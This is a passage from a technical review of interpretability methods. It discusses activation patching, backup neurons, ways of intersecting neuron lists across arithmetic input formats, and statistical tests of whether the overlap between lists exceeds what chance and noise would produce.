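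Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, including neurons and combinations of neurons. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two values in between fairly well. The researchers acknowledge that this shows a smooth response but doesn't rule out other smooth curves. They chose components whose weights raise or lower the logits of words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ among arithmetic neurons.

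A counterweight has a negative effect in the intact model, so researchers can find it with exact patching if they keep the sign of each effect. A completely dormant backup has no effect until something else fails, so patching the intact model misses it. A list of the highest positive effects leaves out both.

Comparing a neuron's total effect with its direct effect gives a rough check for compensation. Kramár and colleagues note that the direct effect is easy to compute for every neuron. If noising a neuron has a direct effect of −1.0 but a total effect of −0.3, later layers have offset 70% of the change. The comparison isn't conclusive, because later layers also use the neuron's output in their normal computation, so a neuron with no direct effect might still matter a great deal through the neurons that read from it.

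### Patching the top neurons together

To measure the neurons' effect as a group, the researcher patches the k highest-ranked neurons at the same time, for values of k from one to several hundred, and plots the change in the metric against k. Each value of k takes one run per prompt, so ten values and 100 prompts need only 1,000 runs. Comparing each joint effect with the sum of the separate effects helps to distinguish the cases in the table above. A joint effect much larger than the sum suggests redundancy, while a much smaller one suggests that the neurons depend on each other.

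*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) re-examined the three name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, which have eight known backups. The model normally favours the right name over the wrong one by 2.57. Disabling the three heads changed this margin by only 0.28, but disabling all 11 heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Joint patching can still miss neurons, because it tests only those that already rank high. In the example where either A or B is enough, both score zero under noising, so neither enters the top k. Gong and colleagues prove that a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of disabling it in the intact model cannot always distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore disable the known components first, then measure how much the effect of disabling each remaining component grows.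 In the example, noising B alone changes the metric by 0, but noising B after A changes it by −10. An irrelevant neuron would change it by 0 both times.

This method scored 0.941 at ranking the eight backups above the other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When the researchers instead disabled other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the method depends on disabling the right components.

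A version that used AtP\* estimates instead of disabling each candidate scored 0.938. This suggests an extra round for neurons that takes little compute. After noising the top k, one would recompute attribution scores on the patched run and add the neurons whose scores grew most to the shortlist. Gong's group tested attention heads, so someone would first have to check that the approach works for neurons.

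### Small sets in brain-to-speech decoders

Two studies found an effect that no single neuron could explain in brain-to-speech decoders, which are neural networks that reconstruct speech from recordings of brain activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (Maghsoudi and Mishra, 2026) and *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders* (Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta, 2026) used recordings from one person who spoke, mimed and imagined the same Mandarin sentences. These three conditions resemble three formats of one problem. The researchers copied the activity of the decoder's neurons from its run on one condition into its run on another, and measured how much closer the reconstructed sound came to the real one.

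In the later study, Maghsoudi and colleagues found that patching a single neuron changed the correlation between the two sounds by about 0.0001 on average, and no neuron stood out. Patching the highest-ranked neurons together improved the decoding of mimed and imagined speech, and spoken recordings were the most useful source. As they patched larger sets of neurons, the improvement peaked and then declined, which they attribute to interference between neurons.

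The neurons seem to interfere with each other, because adding up their separate effects can't explain the peak for spoken activity patched into mimed speech. An additive curve would also peak, but only once the remaining neurons had negative effects. In the decoder's later, recurrent layer, 94% of the 512 neurons had positive effects for that pair, so the additive curve would peak at about 480 neurons. But the recurrent curves generally peaked at smaller sets than the curves for the early, convolutional layer, which has only 64 neurons. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the researchers ranked the neurons and tested the sets on the same recordings.

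In the earlier study, Maghsoudi and Mishra kept activity from the matching spoken sentence in 16 of the 64 convolutional channels and filled the others with activity from an unrelated one. When the 16 channels were a selected set, the decoder's output for imagined speech had a correlation of 0.666 with the real sound, compared with 0.564 for a random block of 16.

Replacing a whole layer gave 0.954, but this figure is hard to interpret as an upper limit. The patch leaves nothing from the imagined recording, so the result should match the decoder's performance on the spoken recording, which was 0.752. The two figures presumably come from different models or sentences.

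The sharing between conditions also depended on the layer. For each mimed sentence, Maghsoudi and colleagues identified the neuron whose spoken activity helped most. The five most frequent of these neurons accounted for 35% of the 200 recordings in the recurrent layer, compared with 13% in the convolutional layer. They also compared the top neurons for two different source conditions. The overlap was roughly five to eight times the level expected by chance in the recurrent layer, but no higher than chance in the convolutional layer. A search limited to the recurrent layer, the later of the two, would have found the sharing and missed the differences. The studies used one participant and one decoder that isn't a language model, so they can't be used to infer where sharing occurs in arithmetic.

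### What exact patching leaves open

Exact patching removes the approximation error, but the result still depends on the prompts and the contrast between them. For example, a parity neuron still scores zero if every pair flips the sign, because flipping the sign doesn't change parity. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching supports no claims about a model's behaviour outside the prompts in the experiment.

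Naganna used the same 100 prompts in both stages, which may also inflate the measured effects of the neurons on the final list. Patching the 200 retained neurons per layer again on 100 new prompts would show which effects persist. This would take 320,000 runs, a tenth as many as the original second stage. Another 320,000 runs, with a changed operand instead of the original contrast, would show which effects depend on the choice of contrast. A neuron that keeps its effect on new prompts but loses it under a different contrast may still belong on the list.

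## Combining the ranked lists across formats and layers

After patching, the researcher has one ranked list of neurons per format and must decide where to cut each list and how to combine them. The table gives invented effects for six neurons in two layers. The number in brackets is the neuron's rank among all six.

| Neuron | Layer | Symbols | Code | Word problem | Worst rank | Smallest effect |
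|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.05 (4) | 0.06 (4) | 0.05 (3) | 4 | 0.05 |
| B | 20 | 0.02 (5) | 0.01 (6) | 0.03 (4) | 6 | 0.01 |
| C | 20 | 0.01 (6) | 0.03 (5) | 0.01 (6) | 6 | 0.01 |
| D | 28 | 0.50 (3) | 0.70 (2) | 0.30 (1) | 3 | 0.30 |
| E | 28 | 0.60 (2) | 0.80 (1) | 0.10 (2) | 2 | 0.10 |
| F | 28 | 0.90 (1) | 0.20 (3) | 0.02 (5) | 5 | 0.02 |

Suppose the researcher wants two neurons per format. They could be the two strongest in the whole model or the strongest in each layer:

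| | Top two in the whole model | Top one in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | F, E | F, A |
| Code | E, D | E, A |
| Word problem | D, E | D, A |
| In every list (intersection) | E | A |
| In at least two lists (majority vote) | D, E | A |
| In any list (union) | D, E, F | A, D, E, F |

The two cuts give shared sets that have no neurons in common. Both sets contain half of each format's list, so counting shared neurons doesn't distinguish them. But neuron E accounts for 20% to 44% of the summed effects in each format, while neuron A accounts for only 2% to 10%. A is in its shared set only because the other neurons in its layer are even weaker.

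### Cutting per layer or over the whole model

De Varda's and Han's groups select the top 1% and the top 0.1% of neurons, respectively, across the whole model. Naganna's group selects the top 200 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer, or 1.4%, and then intersects the lists layer by layer. Selecting neurons within each layer can change the result, but intersecting by layer doesn't, because a neuron has the same layer and index in every format.

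A per-layer cut selects the same number of neurons from every layer, even layers that contribute little. Han and colleagues found that the top neurons for reasoning tasks were concentrated in the middle and late layers, so this cut would add hundreds of early neurons to those lists. If their effects are close to zero, noise largely determines their order, and they will probably lower the overlap between formats. But they will raise the overlap if some of them have small but consistent effects, as A does.

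A whole-model cut avoids this but may select no neurons from some layers, as with layer 20 in the example. Such a layer isn't necessarily unimportant, because compensation by later layers can make its neurons look weaker than they are. Strong neurons in one layer can also displace neurons in another from the list. Suppose the model uses the same layer 20 neurons for word problems and symbols, but also uses many stronger neurons in layer 28 for word problems. The layer 20 neurons may then be excluded from the word-problem list only, which lowers the overlap even though the model uses them equally in both formats.

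Requiring a minimum effect solves part of the problem. With a minimum of 0.10, the lists in the example become D, E and F for symbols and code, and D and E for word problems. The intersection is D and E, however the researcher goes through the layers. But the lists now differ in length, which complicates measures of overlap, and the minimum has to mean the same thing in every format. Reporting how many neurons each layer contributes would show readers how the minimum changed the lists.

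### Rules that avoid a fixed cutoff

The worst rank and the smallest effect each give a neuron a single number, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a cutoff in advance. A neuron is in the intersection of the top-k lists exactly when its worst rank is k or better. Sorting by worst rank therefore shows the order in which neurons enter the shared set as k grows. Sorting by smallest effect does the same for lists that use a minimum effect as the cutoff, as that minimum is lowered.

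The two rules can select different neurons. E has the best worst rank because it comes first or second in every list, but its effect in word problems is only 0.10. D comes third in symbols, yet its effect never falls below 0.30. Unlike the smallest effect, which depends on the neuron's own contribution, the worst rank depends on how strong the other neurons are.

Ranking by the smallest effect across formats makes sense only if the effects are on a comparable scale. In the example, effects are generally smaller in word problems, so that format determines the smallest effect of D, E and F. Dividing each format's effects by the largest one in that format would move F from behind A to slightly ahead of it. De Varda's group uses a metric that already measures each effect as a share of the gap between the two prompts, which makes effects easier to compare across formats.

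The union of the lists contains every neuron that matters in at least one format, so it suits an experiment that tries to disable arithmetic altogether. It doesn't show which neurons the formats share.

### Voting

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, adapted voting theory to lists of neurons. They wanted to compare six methods of finding neurons for linguistic concepts, such as parts of speech, when nobody knows the correct neurons. Their "neurons" were the entries of each layer's output vector, not hidden units of the MLP. They treated each method as a voter and proposed two scores:

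- AvgOverlap is the average Jaccard index between one method's top neurons and those of every other method. It ignores the order within each list.
- NeuronVote first combines the lists into a consensus ranking, using the Borda count from elections. In a list of $s$ neurons, each neuron gets more points the higher it ranks. The score is the Jaccard index between a method's list and the top of the consensus ranking.

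Replacing the methods with formats gives a way to combine the toy lists. With the top three neurons in each format and 3, 2 and 1 points, E gets 7 points, D gets 6, F gets 4 and A gets 1. The consensus list is E, D and F. It matches the lists for symbols and code exactly, so both formats score 1. The word-problem list contains A instead of F and scores 0.5, because two of the four neurons in the combined lists agree. Such scores can identify a format that differs from the rest. (The formula for NeuronVote sorts the points in ascending order, but the ranking it describes needs the highest totals first.)

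The consensus list includes F, even though F has almost no effect in word problems, because its points from symbols and code make up for the points it lacks there. A Borda count is therefore a poor way to select neurons that matter in every format, though it can be useful for choosing candidates.

Fan and colleagues treat agreement between methods as a sign that the selected neurons are correct. But when the ranked lists come from different formats, a difference between them doesn't necessarily mean that one is wrong, since the model may process those formats differently.

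Researchers can also vote over prompts within one format. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, listed the top 10% of units for each of 1,000 prompts and kept the units that appeared in at least half of the lists. They did this for six tasks, including addition, in five models. The units that passed the vote made up 89% of a typical prompt's list when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, but only about 4% when they were neurons. Almost no neurons passed when the threshold was 85% of prompts. The percentages of a typical list are medians for EAP-IG scores, and another scoring method gave a similar contrast.

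Noise in the scores for single prompts may explain part of the result, but arithmetic neurons that respond to particular ranges or remainders would produce the same pattern. Both running studies average over prompts, which combines neurons that matter for different problems into one list. So if two formats share a quarter of their averaged lists, they may not share a quarter of the neurons that matter for any particular problem.

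### What an intersection claims

Calling a neuron shared means claiming that it affects the answer in every format (symbols, code and word problems). Brain-imaging researchers make a similar claim when they say that an area responds to several tasks. Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005), in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, argued that a widely used test did not support such claims.

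The test compared the smallest statistic across the tasks with the values expected if the area responded to none of them, an assumption called the global null hypothesis. Rejecting this hypothesis shows only that the area responds to at least one task. A survey of published research found that scientists very often read such a result as evidence that the area responds to every task.

With three formats, the error can be large. Suppose the tests are independent and the neuron has no effect in any format. The chance that all three statistics exceed a threshold is then the cube of the chance that one does, so an overall error rate of 5% allows each test an error rate of about 37% (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). That puts the threshold at a mean only 0.34 standard errors above zero. A neuron with strong effects in symbols and code but none in word problems would pass the first two tests easily and the third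 37% of the time.

As a correction, Nichols and colleagues recommend comparing the smallest statistic with the ordinary threshold for a single test. At the 5% level, the mean must be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero in every format. This is the same as testing each format separately and taking the intersection, or using the largest of the three p-values. The tests need not be independent, which helps here because all formats contain the same problems.

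Intersecting top-k lists looks like this procedure but isn't equivalent to it, because a high rank is not a test result. Suppose a neuron makes all three lists with these invented values:

| Format | Mean effect | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| Code | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Word problem | 0.010 | 0.008 | −0.003 |

The lower bound, again using 1.645 standard errors, is below zero for word problems, so the evidence supports an effect only in symbols and code. The smallest of the three lower bounds is a convenient single score for the neuron. With hundreds of thousands of neurons, the threshold has to be stricter than 5%. If 10,000 neurons had clear effects in two formats and none in the third, about 500 would pass a 5% threshold by chance. The test should use prompts that weren't used to select the neurons.

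A majority vote makes a weaker claim. *Conjunction revisited* (Friston, Penny and Glaser, 2005), a reply to Nichols and colleagues, reformulated the problem as inferring effects in at least $k$ tasks. For three formats, a majority vote corresponds to $k = 2$. The vote also needs its own threshold, because a neuron that matters only in symbols passes if either of the other two tests gives a false positive. This can happen up to 10% of the time if each test has a 5% false positive rate. Halving each test's rate lowers that limit to 5%.

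Requiring evidence in every format will exclude many shared neurons. If each test detects a real effect 80% of the time and the errors are independent, tests in three formats will all detect it only 51% of the time, and tests in ten formats only 11% of the time. A neuron's absence from the intersection therefore doesn't show that it is specific to one format. For example, a neuron that ranks 190th in symbols and 210th in code falls outside a top-200 intersection, though its effect may be the same in both. To call it specific to symbols, the researcher would have to test whether its effect is smaller in code.

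### Measuring the overlap

The Jaccard index is the number of neurons that two lists have in common, divided by the number that appear in either. If each list has $n$ neurons and $m$ are in both, the union has $2n - m$ neurons, so

$$J = \frac{m}{2n-m}$$

It is easy to misread, because two lists that share half of their neurons have an index of only 0.33. The share of each list that is also in the other is $m/n$, which follows from $J$:

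$$\frac{m}{n} = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

De Varda and colleagues report the index between the top 1% for digits and the top 1% for each language, averaged over 13 models. The overlap was largest for English and smallest for Italian in every model. Han and colleagues' averages for pairs of tasks provide a rough comparison. Arithmetic and computer code, for example, are in the same domain, while arithmetic and social reasoning are in different domains.

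| Comparison | Neurons in each list | Jaccard index | Share of each list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and English words (de Varda) | Top 1% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Digits and Spanish words (de Varda) | Top 1% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Digits and Italian words (de Varda) | Top 1% | 0.069 | 13% |
| Two tasks in the same domain (Han) | Top 0.1% | 0.129 | 23% |
| Two tasks in different domains (Han) | Top 0.1% | 0.030 | 6% |

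The percentages are slightly too high because they were calculated from the average index, rather than by converting each model's index and averaging the results. For two models with indices of 0.05 and 0.25, the average share is 25%, but converting the average index of 0.15 gives 26%.

The rows from the two studies aren't strictly comparable, because the models and cutoffs differ, and longer lists overlap more by chance. Still, a 25% overlap is notable, since Han's group considers an average of 23% substantial and treats it as evidence that tasks belong to the same domain.

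Naganna and colleagues report how many neurons appear in all three of their lists. For Llama-3-8B, the counts are 784 for addition, 803 for subtraction, 733 for multiplication and 768 for division. They state that they keep the top 200 neurons per layer for all later analyses. With 16 layers, each list has 3,200 neurons, so the shared neurons make up 25%, 25%, 23% and 24% of each list for the four operations, respectively.

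These percentages assume lists of 200 neurons per layer. The table of counts doesn't repeat that number, and some of the ablation experiments go up to about 500. If the addition lists had 100 neurons per layer, the shared 784 would be 49% of each list, and with 500 they would be 10%. The counts were lower for the smaller models, from 573 to 661 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 267 to 372 in Llama-3.2-1B. But these models have fewer neurons in total, so a lower count doesn't imply a smaller share.

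The conversion formula also doesn't work for three lists, because the size of the union depends on how many neurons are in exactly two of them. If 24.5% of each list is in all three, the three-way index can range from 0.10, if no neuron is in exactly two lists, to 0.18, if every remaining neuron is. Reporting the share of each list that is in all three along with the index avoids this ambiguity.

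The Jaccard index can also be low because the lists differ in length. If one format has 100 neurons above the minimum effect, another has 1,000, and the longer list contains all of the shorter one, the index is only 0.1. The researcher should report the overlap as a percentage of each list, which here is 100% of the shorter list and 10% of the longer one.

The scoring method also has to be the same for every format. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching on the same tasks and models. The sets of neurons that the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.16. If a researcher used one method for digits and the other for words, the overlap could be small even if the model used the same neurons for both formats.

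### Why similar overlaps led to different conclusions

Naganna and colleagues found that input formats share about 25% of the neurons in each addition list, and de Varda and colleagues found about the same overlap between digits and English words. Yet Naganna and colleagues conclude that arithmetic is "largely form-invariant at the neuron level", while de Varda and colleagues use their results to explain why models so often fail to generalise. The two results differ in several ways despite the similar percentages.

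Naganna's figure is the overlap among all three lists, so the overlap between any two is at least 25% and could be much higher. For example, if code and word problems each share half of the symbol list, and the two halves are unrelated, only a quarter of the symbol list is in all three.

The answers also differ. In all three of Naganna's formats, the model must produce the same single token, such as 66, so a neuron that raises the logit of that token can help in every format. With number words, the model must begin with a token for "sixty" or its Spanish or Italian equivalent. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so one that acts directly on the token 66 may do little for "sixty". De Varda's lists can therefore differ because the answers take different forms, even if the model computes the sum the same way.

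Other choices probably increase the overlap in Naganna's study compared with de Varda's. Naganna's group searches only the late layers and uses only problems that the model solves, whereas de Varda's group searches every layer and includes problems that the model gets wrong. The model makes far more errors on problems written in words than on those written in digits. Naganna's group also bases its final ranking on exact effects, so an approximation error can exclude a shared neuron only by keeping it off the shortlist of 2,000 per layer. The per-layer cut could increase or decrease the overlap.

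The two groups also use the overlap for different purposes. Naganna and colleagues want to know whether the model depends on a common set of neurons. They base their conclusion mainly on experiments that disable the shared neurons or transfer their activations, so the remaining 75% of each list doesn't count against it. But the overlap alone would not justify the word "largely", because most of the neurons on each list are not shared. De Varda and colleagues compare overlaps between formats and models, so it doesn't matter for their purpose whether 25% is a lot. They find that more overlap generally goes with higher accuracy.

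The results are compatible with a model that has a common core of arithmetic neurons but uses less of it in some formats. De Varda and colleagues similarly suggest that all formats draw on a shared set of neurons to different degrees. A direct comparison would apply the same layers, cutoff and filter to digits, code, word problems and number words in one model. If the researchers had saved every neuron's effect on every prompt, most of this comparison would only require sorting the data again.

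Even with identical methods, the amount of overlap doesn't determine whether one format's set would work in another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares variants of the same task, using connections between components instead of neurons. The average Jaccard index between variants, based on the top 5% of connections, ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what varied. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two variants of a task about linking entities to their attributes had an index of 0.46, so each circuit contained 63% of the other. On the first variant, its own circuit recovered 93% of the model's performance, but the second variant's circuit recovered only 39%. On the second variant, its own circuit recovered 108% and the first variant's circuit recovered 96%. The index is the same in both directions, so it can't show that one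 set transfers better than the other.

### Twelve shared neurons in a number comparison

In a smaller study, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) intersected two lists and tested the result. They investigated how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chooses the larger of two numbers. The prompt gave one solved example and then a line such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". The model answered correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers.

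The researchers corrupted the prompt in two ways. In one case they changed the first number, so "99 and 61" became "12 and 61". In the other they changed the second number, so "61 and 99" became "61 and 12". The analysis is the same as it would be for two formats, although these cases share the same wording and so are not different formats.

Earlier steps had shown that an attention head in layer 14 copies information about the first number to the position of the second, where the comparison takes place. There, the model represents each number along its own direction in the residual stream, and the two directions form a plane. When the researchers patched the coordinates on this plane from the clean run into the corrupted one, the model usually answered 12 instead of 61. The patch carried the information that the number in that place was the larger one, not the number 99 itself. Judged by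 the first digit of the answer, the patch worked in 81% of examples when the first number changed and in 95% when the second did.

To find the neurons that use this information, Hindupur and colleagues considered the MLPs of layers 14 and 15. With 18,944 neurons each, these gave 37,888 candidates. The score estimated how much the patch would lose if one neuron could not respond to it:

$$s_i \approx (a_i^{\text{corr}} - a_i^{\text{patched}})\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

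Here $a_i^{\text{corr}}$ is the activation in the corrupted run, $a_i^{\text{patched}}$ is the activation after patching the plane, and $M$ is a logit difference. The gradient comes from the patched run.

They ranked the neurons of both layers together and took the top 20 for each case. The two lists shared twelve neurons, or 60% of each list, for a Jaccard index of 12/28 (0.43). Two random lists of 20 would share about 0.01 neurons on average. Six of the twelve shared neurons were in layer 14 and six were in layer 15, although the selection set no quota for either layer.

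The rankings came from 128 examples, and the tests used 400 others. The researchers had seen the need for separate examples when they fitted directions in the residual stream. One direction fitted to only 16 examples succeeded on all of them but on just 69% of new ones.

In the main test, the researchers patched the plane again but froze the 12 neurons at their values from the unpatched corrupted run. The patch could still affect the rest of the model, but not through these neurons. If they carry the comparison, the model should go back to answering 61 more often. Freezing them significantly reduced the patch's success. The researchers chart the drop alongside two controls, freezing 12 random neurons and freezing all 20 of the top neurons for the case in question.

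The control with all 20 neurons would also be useful in a study of formats, because comparing it with the shared set measures how much the intersection leaves out. If freezing a format's whole list does much more damage than freezing only the shared neurons, then regardless of the Jaccard index, the neurons outside the shared set are important in that format.

The activations of the twelve neurons suggest that those in layer 15 combine partial results from those in layer 14. The layer 14 neurons respond to limited ranges of numbers, or compare the two numbers only within such a range. Some of the layer 15 neurons respond positively whenever the second number is larger and negatively whenever it is smaller. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that the model needs the components they found, because it may be able to reach the same answer by other paths.

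## Testing overlap against chance and noise

Whether a 25% overlap between two formats' neuron lists is large depends on what else could produce it. Random lists share a few neurons, and lists for unrelated tasks share many more. Noise, however, reduces overlap. Lists made from different prompts differ even within one format, so two formats that use exactly the same neurons won't produce identical lists.

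### What random lists would share

Two lists of $n_A$ and $n_B$ neurons, chosen at random from a layer of $N$, share $n_A n_B / N$ neurons on average. For two lists of 200 neurons in one layer of Llama-3-8B, which has 14,336 neurons, the expected overlap is 200² / 14,336, or 2.8. For three lists it is 200³ / 14,336², or 0.04. Over 16 layers, three random lists would share 0.6 neurons on average. Naganna and colleagues found 784 shared neurons for addition, too many to be explained by chance.

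If the top 1% of neurons is chosen across the whole model, two random lists share 1% of their neurons by chance, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.01 / 1.99, or 0.005. But real lists tend to favour certain layers. If both lists fall entirely within the same quarter of the layers, each contains 4% of the neurons there, so they share 4% of their neurons by chance and the index is 0.04 / 1.96, or 0.02. De Varda and colleagues report an index of 0.069 for digits and Italian words, which is 14 times the first chance level but only 3.4 times the second.

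A fair chance level therefore has to respect the layers. With $n_{A,\ell}$ and $n_{B,\ell}$ as the numbers of listed neurons in layer $\ell$, and $N_\ell$ as the layer's size, the expected overlap is

$$E[m] = \sum_\ell \frac{n_{A,\ell}\, n_{B,\ell}}{N_\ell}$$

Repeatedly shuffling the neuron numbers within each layer gives the same average and shows how much the overlap varies by chance. Lists with a fixed number of neurons per layer, like Naganna's, already satisfy this condition.

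### Neurons that rank high for almost any task

Shuffling treats the neurons in a layer as interchangeable, but they aren't. A neuron with a long output vector can have a large gradient in many tasks, and a neuron that raises the logits of all numbers may matter whenever the answer is a number. The overlap between two lists can therefore be far above the chance level even if the neurons they share do no arithmetic.

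Han and colleagues found that even tasks from different domains overlap far more than expected by chance. They compared 46 tasks in six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language (8), formal reasoning (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Two random top-0.1% lists would have a Jaccard index of 0.05%, but tasks from different domains averaged 3.0%, or 60 times as much. Even if every list fell within the same tenth of the layers, the index expected by chance would be only 0.5%. The overlap between two formats of arithmetic should therefore also exceed the overlap between arithmetic and unrelated tasks.

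Tasks within a domain did exceed that level, with an average overlap of 12.9%. Averages for individual models ranged from 11.1% to 14.2% within domains and from 2.3% to 3.5% across them. Among the domains, formal reasoning had the highest average (14.2%) and social reasoning the lowest (8.6%). Formal reasoning also supplies 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs, so the overall average mostly reflects that domain.

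Han's group tested the gap between the two averages by shuffling the tasks' domain labels 10,000 times and recalculating the gap each time. Shuffled labels almost never produced a gap as large as the real one (p < 0.0001). Shuffling tasks instead of pairs is right because each task appears in 45 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. The test supports the claim that overlap follows the domains, but it doesn't support a claim about any particular pair of tasks.

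The result also held at other cutoffs, although the gap narrowed as the lists grew. The chance column assumes that the lists are spread evenly over the layers:

| Neurons in each list | Chance | Different domains | Same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 0.025% | 2.4% | 12.8% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.05% | 3.0% | 12.9% |
| Top 1% | 0.5% | 4.7% | 9.8% |
| Top 5% | 2.6% | 10.2% | 14.1% |

De Varda's study uses the same cutoff as the top-1% row, so its results can be roughly compared with the 4.7% overlap for unrelated tasks in Han's models. The index for digits and English words, 14.5%, is about three times as high, but the 6.9% for digits and Italian is only about 1.5 times as high. Although the models, prompts and contrasts all differ, this suggests that much of the overlap between digits and Italian could come from neurons that aren't specific to arithmetic. Measuring both kinds of overlap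 in the same models would test this.

Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, which could make their lists alike. Han and colleagues tested this in three ways:

- They grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead of by shared neurons, and compared the groups with the four domains. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, shared neurons scored 0.78. The best of four text measures, a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, scored 0.39.
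- They ran a regression over all 1,035 pairs of tasks. Belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after they controlled for each text measure. The coefficient was smallest (0.14) with the sentence model and between 0.38 and 0.47 with the others, so similar meaning may explain part of the overlap.
- They repeated the analysis with GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but fails at the reasoning tasks. It showed a weaker pattern, which nearly disappeared when they left out the language tasks.

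The GPT-2 result is evidence against the idea that the datasets alone create the pattern. But GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both prompts in a reasoning pair. Because its preferences changed so little, its neuron lists for those tasks could be mostly noise, which would also hide any overlap caused by similar wording. A larger model that responds to the contrast between the prompts but often answers wrongly would be a better control.

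Comparing against unrelated tasks can change a conclusion about overlap. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) tests whether code models whose training forced most of their weights to zero use the same connections for differently worded versions of a task. The overlap between versions rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but the overlap between different tasks rose to a comparable level, so the models may have been reusing the same parts for everything.

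For arithmetic, a useful unrelated task would have the same format and answers but no calculation. For example, the model could read "The code is 66" and then repeat the number. If the lists for addition in symbols and addition in code share 25% of their neurons, but the lists for addition and copying in symbols share 22%, most of the overlap probably comes from producing a number. Naganna's group reports no such comparison for the overlap, but its data would allow a partial one. It has a list for each of four operators in each of three formats, so one can check whether addition in symbols shares more neurons with addition in code than with division in symbols.

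A researcher can also remove the general-purpose neurons before comparing formats. In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rank neurons for a target subject, such as mathematics, and for a reference subject. They then select neurons from the top of the target ranking, skipping any that also rank high for the reference, until they have the number they want. In a study of formats, this filter may remove some neurons that arithmetic depends on. Reporting the overlap with and without the filter would show how much it changes the result.

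### How noise shrinks an overlap

Noise removes shared neurons from an intersection of lists, just as it does when each format has its own test. Suppose three formats use the same 200 neurons in a layer, but each neuron has only a 0.7 probability of making any one list. If the errors are independent, only about 69 of the neurons would make all three lists (0.7³ = 0.34). A researcher might then conclude that two thirds of each list is specific to one format, even though all three formats use all 200 neurons.

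The split-half ceiling is the overlap to expect between two lists when the underlying neurons are the same. To measure it, the researcher divides the prompts for one format into two groups, makes a list of neurons from each and calculates the overlap. Both lists come from the same format, so format can't explain any difference between them.

If Naganna's lists have 200 neurons per layer, the 784 shared neurons for addition make up 24.5% of each list. Complete sharing would produce this overlap if each neuron had a 0.63 probability of making a list (the cube root of 0.245). In that case, two lists from separate sets of symbolic prompts would share only about 39% of their neurons (0.63²). If they shared 90% instead, noise could explain little of the shortfall from complete overlap, and most of each list really would differ between formats. The study doesn't report this figure, so its overlap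 could reflect either complete sharing obscured by noise or a real difference between formats.

Measuring the ceiling for addition would be easy, because Llama-3-8B solved at least 20,000 addition problems in each format and the study used only 200 of them. Making the new list from another 100 problems is better than splitting the original 100, because lists made from 50 problems each would be noisier, which would make the measured ceiling too low.

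The ceiling may differ between formats. Suppose both formats use the same neurons, and each neuron makes a symbol list with probability 0.8 and a word-problem list with probability 0.6. Two symbol lists would then share 64% of their neurons, two word-problem lists 36%, and one list of each kind 48%. The ceiling for comparing two formats should therefore be the geometric mean of their separate ceilings, here √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48.

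Such differences matter for de Varda's comparison of languages. The digit list shares about twice as many neurons with the English list as with the Italian one, but the Italian list may be noisier because of the models' errors in Italian. If noise explained the whole gap, a neuron would be about half as likely to appear on the Italian list as on the English one, and two Italian lists from separate problems would share only a quarter as many neurons as two English lists. Such a large difference in noise seems unlikely with 2,000 problems per format, but splitting the problems in half would test it directly.

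The lists for different formats should also come from different problems. If they share problems, the peculiarities of those problems affect both lists and can push their overlap above the split-half ceiling. With the problems split into two groups, the ceiling comes from comparing the two groups' symbols lists, and the overlap between formats comes from comparing each group's symbols list with the other group's code list.

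### How much real lists change between samples

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this kind of instability for connections between components. It used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, making a verb agree with its subject, and choosing a later year than the one in the prompt.

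For a typical connection in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect across prompts was about half the mean. For attribution scores, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is precise enough to distinguish a strong component from one with no effect, but not to rank components whose effects differ by 2%, and many components near the cutoff may be that close.

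Méloux and colleagues then made 100 new datasets by bootstrap resampling, drawing prompts at random from the original set and allowing repeats. The circuits from these datasets had an average Jaccard index of 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The index was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The researchers conclude that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the individual connections are to sampling noise.

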